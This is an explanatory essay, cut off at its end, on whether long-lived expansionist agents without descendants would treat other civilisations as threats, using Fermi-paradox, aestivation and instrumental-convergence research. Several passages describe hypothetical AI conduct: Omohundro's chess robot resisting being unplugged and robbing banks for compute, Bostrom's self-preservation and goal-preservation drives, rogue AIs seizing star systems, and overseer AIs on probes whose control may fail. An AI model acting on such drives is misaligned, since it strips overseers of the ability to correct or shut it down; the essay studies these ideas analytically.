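# Would expansionist agents that do not reproduce see other life as a cosmic threat?

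## What the argument says and what it means not to reproduce

An expansionist agent is a person, machine or unified civilisation that keeps bringing more of space and its resources under its control. People usually picture this expansion as being like life on Earth, where settlers have children, colonies found further colonies, and descendants fill the available room. An agent could also expand without descendants, by living for a very long time and growing. One argument is that such an agent would see growing civilisations elsewhere as rivals for resources, or as something like a cancer. The question is whether that follows, and how much it depends on the agent having no descendants.

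Suppose an undying agent controls a thousand star systems. At the density of stars near the Sun, its domain is some eighty or ninety light years across. Around one of those stars, the agent finds a young civilisation whose population doubles every century. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so if the civilisation fills its own system today and nothing stops it, in a thousand years it will need about as many systems as the agent has. The speed of light would hardly limit its spread on this scale, since ships at a tenth of light speed could cross the whole domain in nine hundred years or less. The agent could ignore the civilisation, bargain with it, confine it to its star or destroy it.

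No single work sets out the whole argument about such an agent. Its parts come from astronomers' writing on why the sky looks empty, philosophers' work on what advanced agents would want, and blog and forum posts. The closest scholarly match is Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, which proposes that old civilisations have already spread and now lie dormant while machines guard their territory, waiting for a colder universe in which computation takes less energy. That paper is about dormancy and barely mentions reproduction, so the numbered premises below are a reconstruction.

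### The Fermi question and self-replicating probes

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is "where are they?" If technological life is common, some of it should be far older than humanity, yet astronomers see no trace of it. The strongest form of the question relies on the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician who developed a theory of self-copying machines. If the number of probes doubles with each generation, thirty-seven doublings produce more than a hundred billion, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) cites estimates as short as ten million years for exploring every star in the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old. Losses slow the spread but do not end it as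 long as the probes replicate faster than they fail, a condition that *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states explicitly.

With such probes, one agent could take a thousand systems, or a billion, from a single starting point. Sandberg and colleagues draw on an earlier calculation that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send colonising devices to almost every other system in a large part of the visible universe. A young civilisation is therefore worth watching even while it is small, because its growth might be impossible to stop after one successful launch.

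### Three ways of not reproducing

In this argument, reproduction means making new agents that decide for themselves and can pass on changed goals or traits. Replication means copying machines or bodies, whether or not the copies are independent agents. A factory that makes a million identical drones under one controller is replicating but not reproducing, because the drones don't decide for themselves. Writers on evolution use the words differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Richard Dawkins held that natural selection requires "replicators", a generalisation of genes, while other accounts require only reproduction.

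A non-reproducing agent, then, may grow and replicate its equipment but makes no independent successors. Three rather different things fit that description.

- **A society of immortals whose numbers stay constant.** Nobody dies, so zero population growth, the state in which births and deaths balance, requires that nobody is born either. William Newman and Carl Sagan considered immortals of this sort when they modelled the settlement of the galaxy. Such a society contains many deciders, who may quarrel, and it expands only if the existing members each want more.
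- **A single agent that grows by adding parts.** It acquires computers, sensors and mines as a tree acquires branches. There is one decider throughout, and growth makes it bigger.
- **A singleton that copies machines but no independent decision-makers.** A singleton, as Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain.

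Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not rule out reproduction. He counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and allows that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. Those agents could presumably have children. An argument about an agent that is both unified and childless therefore needs a separate assumption for each.

The copying singleton also depends on a distinction between equipment and agents that may be hard to maintain. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that for a civilisation of computerised minds, the distinction between exploring by probe and colonising disappears, since explorers and colonists travel on the same ships. A probe that can mine an asteroid, build a shipyard and handle surprises light years from home already makes many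 decisions on its own.

### Growth without reproduction in an aspen grove

Some well-studied organisms can spread widely by growth alone, without reproducing. Quaking aspens send up new trunks from a common root system, so what looks like a wood of separate trees can be one plant. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole genetic individual a genet. Pando, the largest known aspen clone, has about 47,000 trunks on some 43 hectares of Utah. A trunk lives for 110 years on average, while estimates of the clone's age run from 12,000 to 37,000 years. Pando has spread widely and replaced its trunks a hundred times over. On one common reading, all of this is growth, and none of the trunks are offspring.

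Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives extreme examples of that reading. Strawberries send out runners that take root and then easily break, leaving the plants disconnected. Dandelions can make seeds without sex, and the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed that all the plants descended from one original seed in this way are still a single individual, in effect a very large tree with no trunk. On that view, machines around a thousand stars could perhaps be a single individual too.

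Godfrey-Smith rejects this way of counting. A dividing bacterium copies its own genes, so by the same rule bacteria would reproduce only when they mutated, yet bacteria plainly evolve. Evolution requires only that the new units vary, differ in how many further units they produce, and pass their differences on. Ramets can do all of that, because no long-lived body copies itself perfectly. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 single-letter mutations each time a human cell divides, so two cells that are each forty divisions from their common ancestor differ at about 144 places. Distant trunks of an old aspen clone may have been diverging for thousands of years.

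The same test works for an interstellar agent. Whether its parts came from one blueprint matters less than whether they can develop different goals and pass them on to the parts they build. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, calls growth and reproduction "not really different", since either gives life an incentive to spread. That seems right if the question is only whether life spreads. But the distinction matters to how a spreading agent regards others, because only reproduction creates new parties whose aims may conflict with those of the old ones.

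### Staying one agent across light years

Unlike an aspen's trunks, which share a root system, the parts of an interstellar agent are linked by signals that take a long time to arrive. In the thousand-star domain, a question sent from one edge to the other gets an answer after 160 to 180 years, by which time the young civilisation has more than tripled. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster, and add that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off the parts of an intergalactic civilisation from one another. Each part must therefore act alone for long stretches.

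An agent might remain a single mind by thinking slowly. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a civilisation would not notice communication delays if its sense of time slowed along with its computing. How much the delays matter depends on its goals. Happiness can arise locally, but some projects need information from everywhere before they can take the next step. A slow central mind would also be at a disadvantage against neighbours that double every century, so it would still need local machinery with authority to act.

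So the parts have to reach the same decisions independently. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that decisions made before launch could hold even after colonies lose contact, particularly if those decisions are self-enforcing. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe carry a copy of an overseeing AI. The overseer keeps a decisive advantage over any settlement that grows up around it, and lets no further probe leave without another copy aboard. Forethought intends this for diverse colonies that mostly govern themselves, with the overseer forbidding only a few very serious harms. An agent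 that wanted no successors could use the same overseers without the colonies. It would also face a weakness that Forethought concedes. If the overseers are identical, they share any flaw, but varying them makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic about control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that distance makes colonies very hard to control, and that one sustained failure can negate all the successes. The problem gets worse as colonies multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a thousand colonies has a one-in-ten-thousand chance per century of breaking away from control. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in the first century and above 99.9 per cent over ten thousand years. Hanson expects a civilisation that fears population explosions and value drift (gradual change in the goals of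 an agent, its copies or its successors) to be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit.

This is a problem for the argument, because the agents that object most to independent successors would have the strongest reason to stay at home, while agents less worried about successors would do the expanding. An agent could expand without creating independent successors only if it copied itself extremely faithfully, and opinions differ on how hard that is. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* holds that design can prevent errors from accumulating over the generations, whereas *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* lists encoding errors among the possible results of self-replication. It seems best to treat non-reproduction as a matter of degree, and as something an expansionist agent has to keep working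 to maintain.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. The agent wants something that the growth of other life reduces.
2. The agent expects that growth to continue unless something stops it.
3. The agent can suppress the other life at an acceptable cost.
4. No cheaper response, such as waiting, trading or fencing the newcomers in, would protect what the agent wants.

Therefore the agent will treat growing life as a threat and suppress it.

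Non-reproduction is not one of these premises, so it can affect the argument only through the reasons for believing them. One way to test whether it does is to replace the agent with a civilisation that is equally old, patient and united but whose members have descendants, and ask whether any premise becomes less plausible.

The premise about what agents want still holds if the agents reproduce. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, which makes resources an instrumental goal, one wanted because it helps with others. A civilisation with descendants needs resources too, and probably more of them. A defender of the argument could reply that an undying agent loses resources from its own future, while a mortal parent loses them only from its descendants' future. But that difference depends on how long the agent lives, not on whether it reproduces. It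 also matters less if the parent's civilisation has a low discount rate, meaning that it values a benefit only slightly less for each year of delay. Sandberg and colleagues expect low rates in any mature civilisation that has made itself safe. Not reproducing might even remove the wish to expand. The forum post *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* reports a proposal by Martin Rees and Mario Livio that AI might escape the laws of evolution and so be non-expansionist. The post considers it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its creators and then stay put.

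Non-reproduction is most plausibly relevant to the premise about continued growth. An agent that adds parts when it chooses can also choose to stop, whereas the young civilisation doubles through the actions of billions of separate members, none of whom can promise that the rest will stop. The agent might reasonably doubt that the newcomers can control their growth. This reasoning is a reconstruction. The closest published version is a personal blog post, *Kardashev and Drake were wrong*, which describes a galaxy of quiet civilisations that grow slowly or not at all and would have to respond to any hint of exponential growth. A reproducing civilisation with strict birth control would fit that description equally well. According to the post, exponential growth also always reaches a final limit. If so, the agent might just wait for the crash, provided the newcomers did not use up too much first.

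The premise about cost depends on the civilisation's unity and age. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a mature civilisation could prevent misbehaviour by primitive civilisations inside its territory. This would be easier for a single agent, which has no factions that might shelter them. A united civilisation with descendants would have the same advantage, which a society of quarrelling immortals would lack.

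The closest source to the argument describes a response that is far milder than extermination and takes fewer resources. Sandberg and colleagues describe dormant civilisations that leave autonomous systems behind to watch their territory and prevent activities that lower its value, for example by banning the launch of self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. The same systems restrain any part of the dormant civilisation that tries to become active early. Such a ban leaves a young civilisation alive at its own star. Merely waiting, however, carries a risk that Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's two co-authors, describes in the forum post *Hidden universal expansion*. A weaker civilisation with enough warning could flee at a significant fraction of light speed and, during its flight, develop technology to harm its pursuers. Delay is therefore risky for every expander, with or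 without descendants.

*A simple model of grabby aliens* (Hanson, 2021) also gives a worked example of the swap. It describes "grabby" civilisations that expand rapidly, never die, and prevent new grabby civilisations from arising in the volumes they control. "Never die" applies to the civilisations rather than their members, and in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* getting grabby means filling the universe with one's descendants. So in this model, agents that reproduce without restraint also suppress newcomers.

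### Four verdicts on other life

"Threat" covers several attitudes, and they lead to different behaviour.

An agent may find other life **irrelevant**. It then plans without considering the newcomers and may destroy them by accident, as builders destroy an anthill in Berezin's comparison. This can happen even if none of the four premises holds.

Other life is an **obstacle** when it occupies something the agent has a use for now, such as a planet's worth of metal. This requires only a narrow form of the premise about wants, one that doesn't involve growth. Other life is no longer a problem for the agent once it moves out of the way.

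A **competitor** has aims of its own and may later take resources or fight for them. Judging something to be a competitor requires all of the argument's premises, and that judgment underlies Armstrong's worry about runaways. Deals are still possible, because a party with aims can accept terms.

An agent that judges newcomers to be a **cancer** treats their growth itself as the fault, whatever they want. One of the closest statements of this view is *Anthropics and a cosmic immune system*, a poorly received forum post that imagines galaxy-sized living things whose "dark-matter antibodies" destroy any small life that begins to act on the scale of stars. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts a milder version, Sagan and Newman's warning that unconstrained probes could become an infection of the galaxy. An agent that reaches this verdict in effect assumes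 that no less drastic response works, since a tumour can't be bargained with. Because a cancer begins among the body's own cells, the comparison fits a rebellious outpost of the agent better than it fits strangers.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether expansionist agents see other life as a threat. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues assume that "loud" aliens prevent advanced life from appearing in the volumes they control, but the aliens could do this out of indifference, appetite for resources or policy. In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Vinding (2024) describes expansionist aliens who spread just as far but quietly, which suggests that wide expansion need not bring immediate suppression of other life.

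These views have different implications if the young civilisation in the thousand-star domain stops doubling and settles at a constant number around its own star. An agent that saw it as irrelevant would be no less dangerous to it. An agent that saw it as an obstacle would still want its planet. An agent that saw it as a competitor would now face a weaker one, though it could still build weapons. Only an agent that saw it as a cancer would no longer have a reason to object, and only if it believed the change would last.

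## Which goals would make other life a threat

The argument's first premise is that the agent wants something that the growth of other life reduces. That depends on the goal, and there is very little research on what expansionist aliens would want. The forum post *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that values largely determine whether two expanding civilisations cooperate or fight when they meet, and that predicting those values is no harder than modelling how fast aliens spread, which researchers have already attempted. That seems optimistic, since a model of spread can rely on the speed of light and the distances between stars. We can still take some plausible goals one at a time and ask whether other life would get in the way of each.

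### Wanting to have something and wanting it to exist

Suppose one agent wants to be happy itself, and another wants happiness to exist, no matter whose it is. If they discover a planet of ten billion happy people, the first agent gains nothing from the people but could use the planet's metal. The second agent wants happiness like theirs to exist, and it didn't have to create it.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, draw much the same distinction. They call a civilisation selfish if it places intrinsic value (value for its own sake) only on what belongs to itself, such as its members' lives, and universalist if it places equal intrinsic value on the same things wherever they occur.

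A universalist agent may still gain by taking over if the newcomers are bad at producing what it values. Suppose the agent gets 1 unit of value from each star it uses, the newcomers get *e* units of that same value from each of theirs, and removing the newcomers uses up *c* units per star. The agent then gains from a takeover if 1 − *c* > *e*. If *c* is 0.1, newcomers who are 95 per cent as productive as the agent are safe, but those who are half as productive are not. For an agent that must have the thing itself, *e* is always zero, so it gains from a takeover whenever removing the newcomers uses up less value than the stars yield. This sketch leaves out bargaining and the chance of losing.

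The table applies the distinction to seven goals. It assumes that the other life is growing and that the agent cares about nothing else.

| Goal | If the agent must have it | If it must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Value that rises without limit with resources | Threat: every star the newcomers keep is a star the agent lacks | Asset if they produce the same value about as well; otherwise a threat |
| A target that can be satisfied | Indifference once the agent has enough, unless the newcomers could undo it | Asset if they meet part of the target; otherwise indifference |
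| Survival | Threat if they could ever become dangerous; otherwise indifference | Asset if the aim is that some intelligent life survives, since they are a second chance |
| Keeping the cosmos unchanged | Threat if they will reach the part the agent wants to keep | Threat anywhere, because their growth changes things |
| Knowledge | Asset as something to study, until they compete for equipment or become dangerous | Asset: their discoveries count too |
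| The flourishing of life | Threat if only the agent's own kind of life counts | Asset, unless they crowd out other living things |
| The reduction of suffering | Indifference, unless they could hurt the agent | Threat if their growth adds suffering; asset if they help to prevent it |

### Selfish and universalist reasons for harm

The premise is easiest to defend for an agent that places ever greater value on larger domains, without limit. If each extra star is worth as much as the last, the agent can always gain by expanding, and anything the young civilisation keeps is a permanent loss to the agent.

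Baum and colleagues list some less obvious selfish motives. Aliens might want to spread a belief, to use humans as customers or miners, or to keep them for entertainment, as zoos keep sea lions. Humans would then be useful to the aliens but could still suffer great harm. Being eaten seems less likely, because a society that can travel between stars has presumably solved its food problem. Baum and colleagues also cite the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, who suggested that aliens might want to be the only power in the galaxy and eliminate other life when it starts to get in the way. Plentiful resources would not satisfy such aliens, because their goal would be supremacy itself.

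They expect a selfish civilisation that lives within its means to have little need for Earth. But they also allow for a "maximally expansive" one, which would grow as fast as it sustainably can, consume whatever it reaches, and probably destroy humanity if humanity got in the way.

Universalists have different reasons. They might conclude that Earth's matter would support more lives, or more of whatever else they value, if someone else used it (the case where *e* is small). Universalists who value civilisations as such would ordinarily spare humanity, but they might notice its rapid and destructive growth, doubt that it could change course, and destroy it early, while that was still easy, to save the other civilisations it would later displace. Aliens who valued ecosystems could decide to destroy humanity for the sake of Earth's ecosystems alone. Baum and colleagues point out that some humans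 already argue that ecosystems would be better off with far fewer people or none.

Baum and colleagues come closest to the argument about cosmic threats in their case of the protective universalist, which does not require the agent to want anything for itself. Because of this case, they advise humanity against looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, and they note that distant observers could detect the greenhouse gases in Earth's atmosphere. They give no probabilities for any of their scenarios, so their advice assumes only that this motive is possible.

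An agent that wanted the cosmos to stay as it is would also object to growth, whatever the newcomers intended. It can't guard a region without putting something there, so it would presumably send as little as possible, perhaps a few watching machines per star. If it counted forests and microbes as part of the cosmos it was preserving, it would object only to life that spreads or builds, and would leave alone a civilisation that stayed small. The closest published idea seems to be one that Berezin attributes to Sagan and William Newman, that intelligent races would give up uncontrolled growth themselves and try to destroy any life that did not. Their motive, though, could just as well be survival as preserving the cosmos.

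Agents that want to reduce suffering can be the most determined opponents. Sandberg and colleagues consider a negative utilitarian civilisation, which cares only about reducing suffering, meeting another that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The first gains by shrinking the second's resources, even if it uses up its own to do so. Threatening to ruin the disputed territory might deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not this one. And if happiness never makes up for suffering, almost any growing population of creatures that can suffer is a threat, however well most of them live. But wars also cause suffering, and *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* suggests that conflicts which cause a lot of it are less likely with aliens who care about it more. Such an agent would probably rather prevent life from arising than attack it later.

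### Survival and resources as means to other ends

The rows of the table overlap in practice, because an agent with one goal may need to pursue others as means to it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to get both, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers in addition to chess, because it would then play less chess.

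Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that an agent acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Most resources are in space, and whoever gets to a region first can keep others out, so an agent with these drives would want to be first everywhere.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, resource acquisition and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

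The thesis makes satisfiable targets look less safe than they do in the table. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to check that there were 32, to check the check, and so on. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop if it gave up nothing by using more resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could likewise use resources from distant stars to build defences around the planet and computers to plan how to use it. With self-replicating probes, it would need few resources to begin.

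But that reasoning works only while expansion takes little effort and carries little risk. Bostrom makes this point about the paperclips, and his description of probes colonising much of the observable universe assumes that no intelligent life is there already. He adds that powerful rivals would complicate matters in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". An agent with 32 paperclips might well take an empty star system to run more tests, but it is much less clear that it would fight for an occupied one, since a war could endanger the paperclips it has.

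Gallow makes a more general objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, that resources and survival would be valuable to have and that it would be rational to pursue them, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would be more likely to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and making choices that leave it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

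One could reply that resources are useful largely because they keep later choices open, so the third bias might bring back much of the original thesis. Gallow accepts that gaining resources and keeping choices open can overlap in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same. Expansionist agents, however, have already shown that they want more of space, so they are not a random sample of agents. Gallow's result is therefore better evidence about how many agents would become expansionist than about what they would do afterwards. His distinction between having and pursuing still applies to them. An agent might be better off if its neighbours didn't exist, but worse off if it tried to get rid of them.

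An agent that wants what others have could try to get it in different ways. Trade is the first method on Omohundro's list, ahead of manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane applies the two instrumental goals to extraterrestrial civilisations and concludes that information is the resource worth getting from elsewhere, because moving materials between stars would cost more than mining or making them at home. Other inhabited planets hold a great deal of it. Lane suggests that on a planet without hooked seeds, nobody might think of Velcro, since its inventor got the idea from burdock seeds that stuck to his socks and coat. Other civilisations are also the hardest dangers to deal with, because a society that can leave its home star can escape most natural dangers.

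So other life is both an asset and a threat. Lane pictures an alien society divided between Explorers, who want to learn, and Defenders, who want to be safe. They could agree to send hidden probes to any promising planet. The probes would study it for as long as that was safe, perhaps thousands of years, and would avoid contact, partly because contact would make the local culture less distinctive and so less informative. If the inhabitants' technology advanced too far, the probes would end the threat. A long-lived society might treat a danger a million years away much as humans treat one a century away, and so would act that much earlier.

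The claim about materials is the weakest point. It is convincing for goods that someone has to ship home, but an agent that wants more happiness or more computing can produce them where the matter already is. Lane's conclusion therefore best fits agents that want to survive or to learn about the world. It doesn't fit an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, to use Bostrom's example, because that agent would learn nothing useful from studying other life such as burdock.

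### Indifference, with and without destruction

In his "first in, last out" proposal, Berezin argues that the first life to reach interstellar travel necessarily eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion, most likely without noticing. He compares this to builders destroying an anthill.

Berezin's proposal defines life broadly enough to include biological organisms, rogue AIs and planet-sized minds. They only have to grow, and he explicitly doesn't require them to be intelligent. He argues that nearly the same processes determine the probability that life becomes detectable from Earth and the probability that several independent kinds of life meet while expanding, so if the first is tiny, the second is too. Whoever expands first will therefore usually find nobody able to resist. Good intentions don't help, because one bad actor can seize what the others have left alone, and nobody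 can prevent bad actors from appearing on an interstellar scale. For example, a single rogue AI could turn every solar system in a supercluster into a supercomputer.

Berezin concludes from humanity's existence that it is probably the first to arrive, an appeal to an observer selection effect. He considers this prospect worse than extinction, because it means humanity will destroy everybody else.

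A probe that can find and mine an asteroid could presumably detect a city, so the claim that the expander would not notice other life is hard to take literally. More plausibly, the machines would detect the city but have no instruction to avoid it. A fairly small change in the agent's goals would then protect the inhabitants, and the proposal depends on at least one expander lacking that change. It also depends on nobody being able to stop bad actors, which a singleton would be trying to do if it put an overseer on every probe. Berezin would reply that forces stronger than individual intentions, such as free-market capitalism on Earth, push societies towards growth anyway. That argument relies on selection for expansionist values, so it is stronger for a society with many competing members than for a single agent.

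In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) also starts from indifference but reaches a much milder result. He simulates the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets with life. Because the factors are uncertain, he draws each from a wide range of values 100,000 times. In his base case, artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way in about 48 per cent of runs, biological intelligence dominates in about 16 per cent, and the galaxy is empty in the rest. These figures assume that artificial intelligence dominates wherever both exist.

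He then asks how such an intelligence would behave, in a section he calls "speculative at best". He imagines that a biological species sends out a self-replicating AI to prepare planets for it. The AI's first objective is its makers' survival. From that it derives two more, to survive itself and to become more intelligent. It would probably consider an unrelated biological species neither a threat nor a resource. Biological intelligences would be too scarce to compete with it seriously. It would ignore them or study them out of scientific interest. Two artificial intelligences that met would merge, since each would want the other's knowledge.

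There are at least two problems with this. The first is that judging a biological species by its present abilities seems short-sighted, since it can build an artificial intelligence, as De Visscher's own story requires. Lane, by contrast, concludes that AI makes young civilisations more dangerous because it speeds up their technology. De Visscher can answer that the new AI would simply join the old one, and he suggests that an alien AI might wait for humanity to build something worth absorbing. The second problem is that this answer relies on merging. If Bostrom is right that agents have a strong reason to keep their final goals, neither party would readily join a mind with different ones. Bostrom does allow for exceptions, such as when an agent changes its goals to make its promises credible. Omohundro also thinks a defeated system would accept changed goals if the alternative was destruction,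 though a merger on those terms would look rather like conquest.

Berezin's agent and De Visscher's are both indifferent to other life, but they differ in how much they need. De Visscher's AI spreads thinly and wastes little, so it can leave biological species where they are. Berezin's expander uses every solar system, so it kills other life in the process.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

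An agent that wants as much as possible, but only later, might have its own reason to see other life as a threat. Sandberg and colleagues describe civilisations that lie dormant for a long time, and call this wait aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

1. Erasing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost, known as Landauer's limit. It is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature, so the cost falls in proportion to the temperature.
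2. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by running reversibly, meaning that every step could be undone. But errors still creep in, and correcting them requires erasing bits.
3. Refrigeration doesn't get round the limit, because cooling takes energy too. The most efficient arrangement is to release heat into the coldest natural surroundings. In the long run that will be the background radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero.
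4. As the universe expands, that radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by a faint radiation that the accelerating expansion itself produces.
5. Dividing 3 by that floor gives about 10³⁰. A joule saved until then could pay for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as a joule spent today.

By this estimate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at the end of the wait, would support more computation than the observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues accept that the practical gain would be smaller. They describe a more realistic system that runs at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, a temperature the universe will reach in some 270 billion years. Step 5 then gives a gain of about 300 million times, which is still large but far below 10³⁰.

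The agent must also value computation, or something with similar energy needs, and must keep wanting more of it. An agent with a bounded goal could eventually meet it from local matter without expanding. The agent also needs enough internal agreement that no part of it starts using resources early. It must be extremely patient too, because a 10³⁰-fold gain is worth waiting 1.4 trillion years for only if the agent discounts the future by less than about one part in twenty billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an agent could get around this by switching itself off, since it would experience the wait as an instant and might discount only the time it experiences.

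Such an agent would see anyone who computes now as wasteful, because each joule that a young civilisation spends on its own thinking could have powered vastly more thinking later. It would object even to newcomers who shared its values completely, because they would be pursuing those values too early. In the notation used earlier, *e* could be as low as 10⁻³⁰.

But this complaint doesn't apply to everything newcomers do. A star converts only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its whole life, which is why Sandberg and colleagues think a dormant civilisation could let the stars burn. A young civilisation that lives on sunlight uses energy the agent would have lost anyway. The agent loses resources it could have saved if the newcomers start converting matter into energy in bulk, or if they spread and keep what they take. This gives a patient saver a good reason to impose limits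 such as the launch ban described earlier, but a much weaker reason to exterminate them.

#### Objections to waiting

In a forum discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one commenter asked why an agent that can accept the loss of all that starlight would care that some impatient civilisation had built solar collectors around the stars. Presumably the agent could tolerate losing 0.07 per cent but not losing everything to an expanding rival. The commenter's other point is harder to answer. For a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, 0.07 per cent is the mass of about seventy million stars. An agent with an unlimited appetite for resources would surely try to save it, and astronomers ought to see the engineering.

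Another commenter proposed an agent that values extra computation less the more it has, so that value grows roughly like a logarithm. If it owned 10²⁰ star systems, it could give latecomers a trillionth of its holdings, or a hundred million systems, and lose little value. It might do so out of kindness or as part of some exchange. The same commenter noted that such an agent would be keen to make its survival certain, so it would tolerate newcomers only if they couldn't endanger it. The commenter added that this reasoning fails altogether if the first coloniser is a negative utilitarian.

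The most serious objection is to the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that erasing a bit uses up negentropy, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature. The calculation by Sandberg and colleagues assumes that the disorder from each erasure has to go into the background radiation, but today it doesn't have to. The universe is full of hot things near cold things, and an engine running between the two can power the erasures and leave the disorder in the colder one. If nothing leaks into the background, the agent loses nothing by computing now instead of later.

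Waiting helps only when the agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used it up, so that everything it owns is at one temperature. Bennett and colleagues calculate what happens next. If the agent's matter is at temperature *T*ᵣ and the background is at *T*, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*).

This comes to 6.7 when the agent's matter is ten times as warm as the background, and to about 992 when it is a thousand times as warm. An agent that used each small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing from the later cooling, so waiting does help at that stage. Even then, the agent could delay having to wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it as a new cold reservoir, for as long as it could find matter to build containers.

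Bennett and colleagues nearly reverse the original conclusion. They argue that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including inert matter that is otherwise useless. The same holds for any goal that requires work, such as rearranging galaxies into art. They caution that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions.

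If they are right, the patient saver becomes an ordinary rival for resources, and an unusually greedy one. It could still object to some waste, since anyone who lets heat escape into the background, as humans do, loses something that a careful agent could have kept. But on this account the Sun wastes far more than any civilisation that lives on its light, so an agent that objected to the waste would have to start with the stars.

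### What non-reproduction adds once the goal is fixed

Few of the verdicts in the table would change if the agent were a civilisation with descendants, because most of them depend on the goal and on what the newcomers do.

If an agent's goal is unknown, the fact that it does not reproduce could still be evidence about that goal. An agent might refuse to make independent successors because it wants things for itself, or because it trusts no one else to pursue its aims. Omohundro remarks that even an agent with copies will usually want to preserve itself, since it is more certain of its own commitment than of theirs. An agent too suspicious to make successors would be unlikely to trust strangers. However, an agent might simply have no use for successors, so this evidence is weak.

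The need to survive gives a non-reproducing agent a more direct reason to see other life as a threat. A civilisation with many independent branches can lose one and carry on, whereas an agent with a single decision-maker could lose everything in one attack, so it might be quicker to see danger. But a non-reproducing agent may still replicate its equipment, and Omohundro expects agents to spread copies of themselves over a wide area to guard against such a loss. Bostrom adds that for software, which can move between bodies, the continuation of its goals may matter more than the survival of any particular machine. Only agents that care about one irreplaceable mind, or that can't keep their copies faithful, would then be more vulnerable.

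Not reproducing, however, makes an agent less likely to come into conflict with its neighbours over resources, unless its own appetite for them has no limit. An agent that needs a hundred stars to meet its target will still need a hundred a million years later. If a civilisation whose members need a hundred stars between them doubles its numbers every century, it will need a thousand in about 330 years, even if no individual wants more than before. Lane expects long-lived civilisations to have stable populations and, partly for that reason, to need little from other stars. He adds that a post-biological civilisation would probably not reproduce at all.

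## Models of growth and selection

A population that doubles every century will outgrow any fixed number of stars, but the top speed of its ships keeps it from doubling for long. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), a report they later published in *Icarus*, Newman and Sagan modelled how civilisations spread through the galaxy under such limits. They also asked how immortals would behave, so their report is probably the closest thing to a mathematical treatment of expansion without descendants.

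### How long a population can keep doubling

For a single planet, Newman and Sagan use the logistic equation, a standard description of a population with limited food or space:

d*N*/d*t* = *γN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

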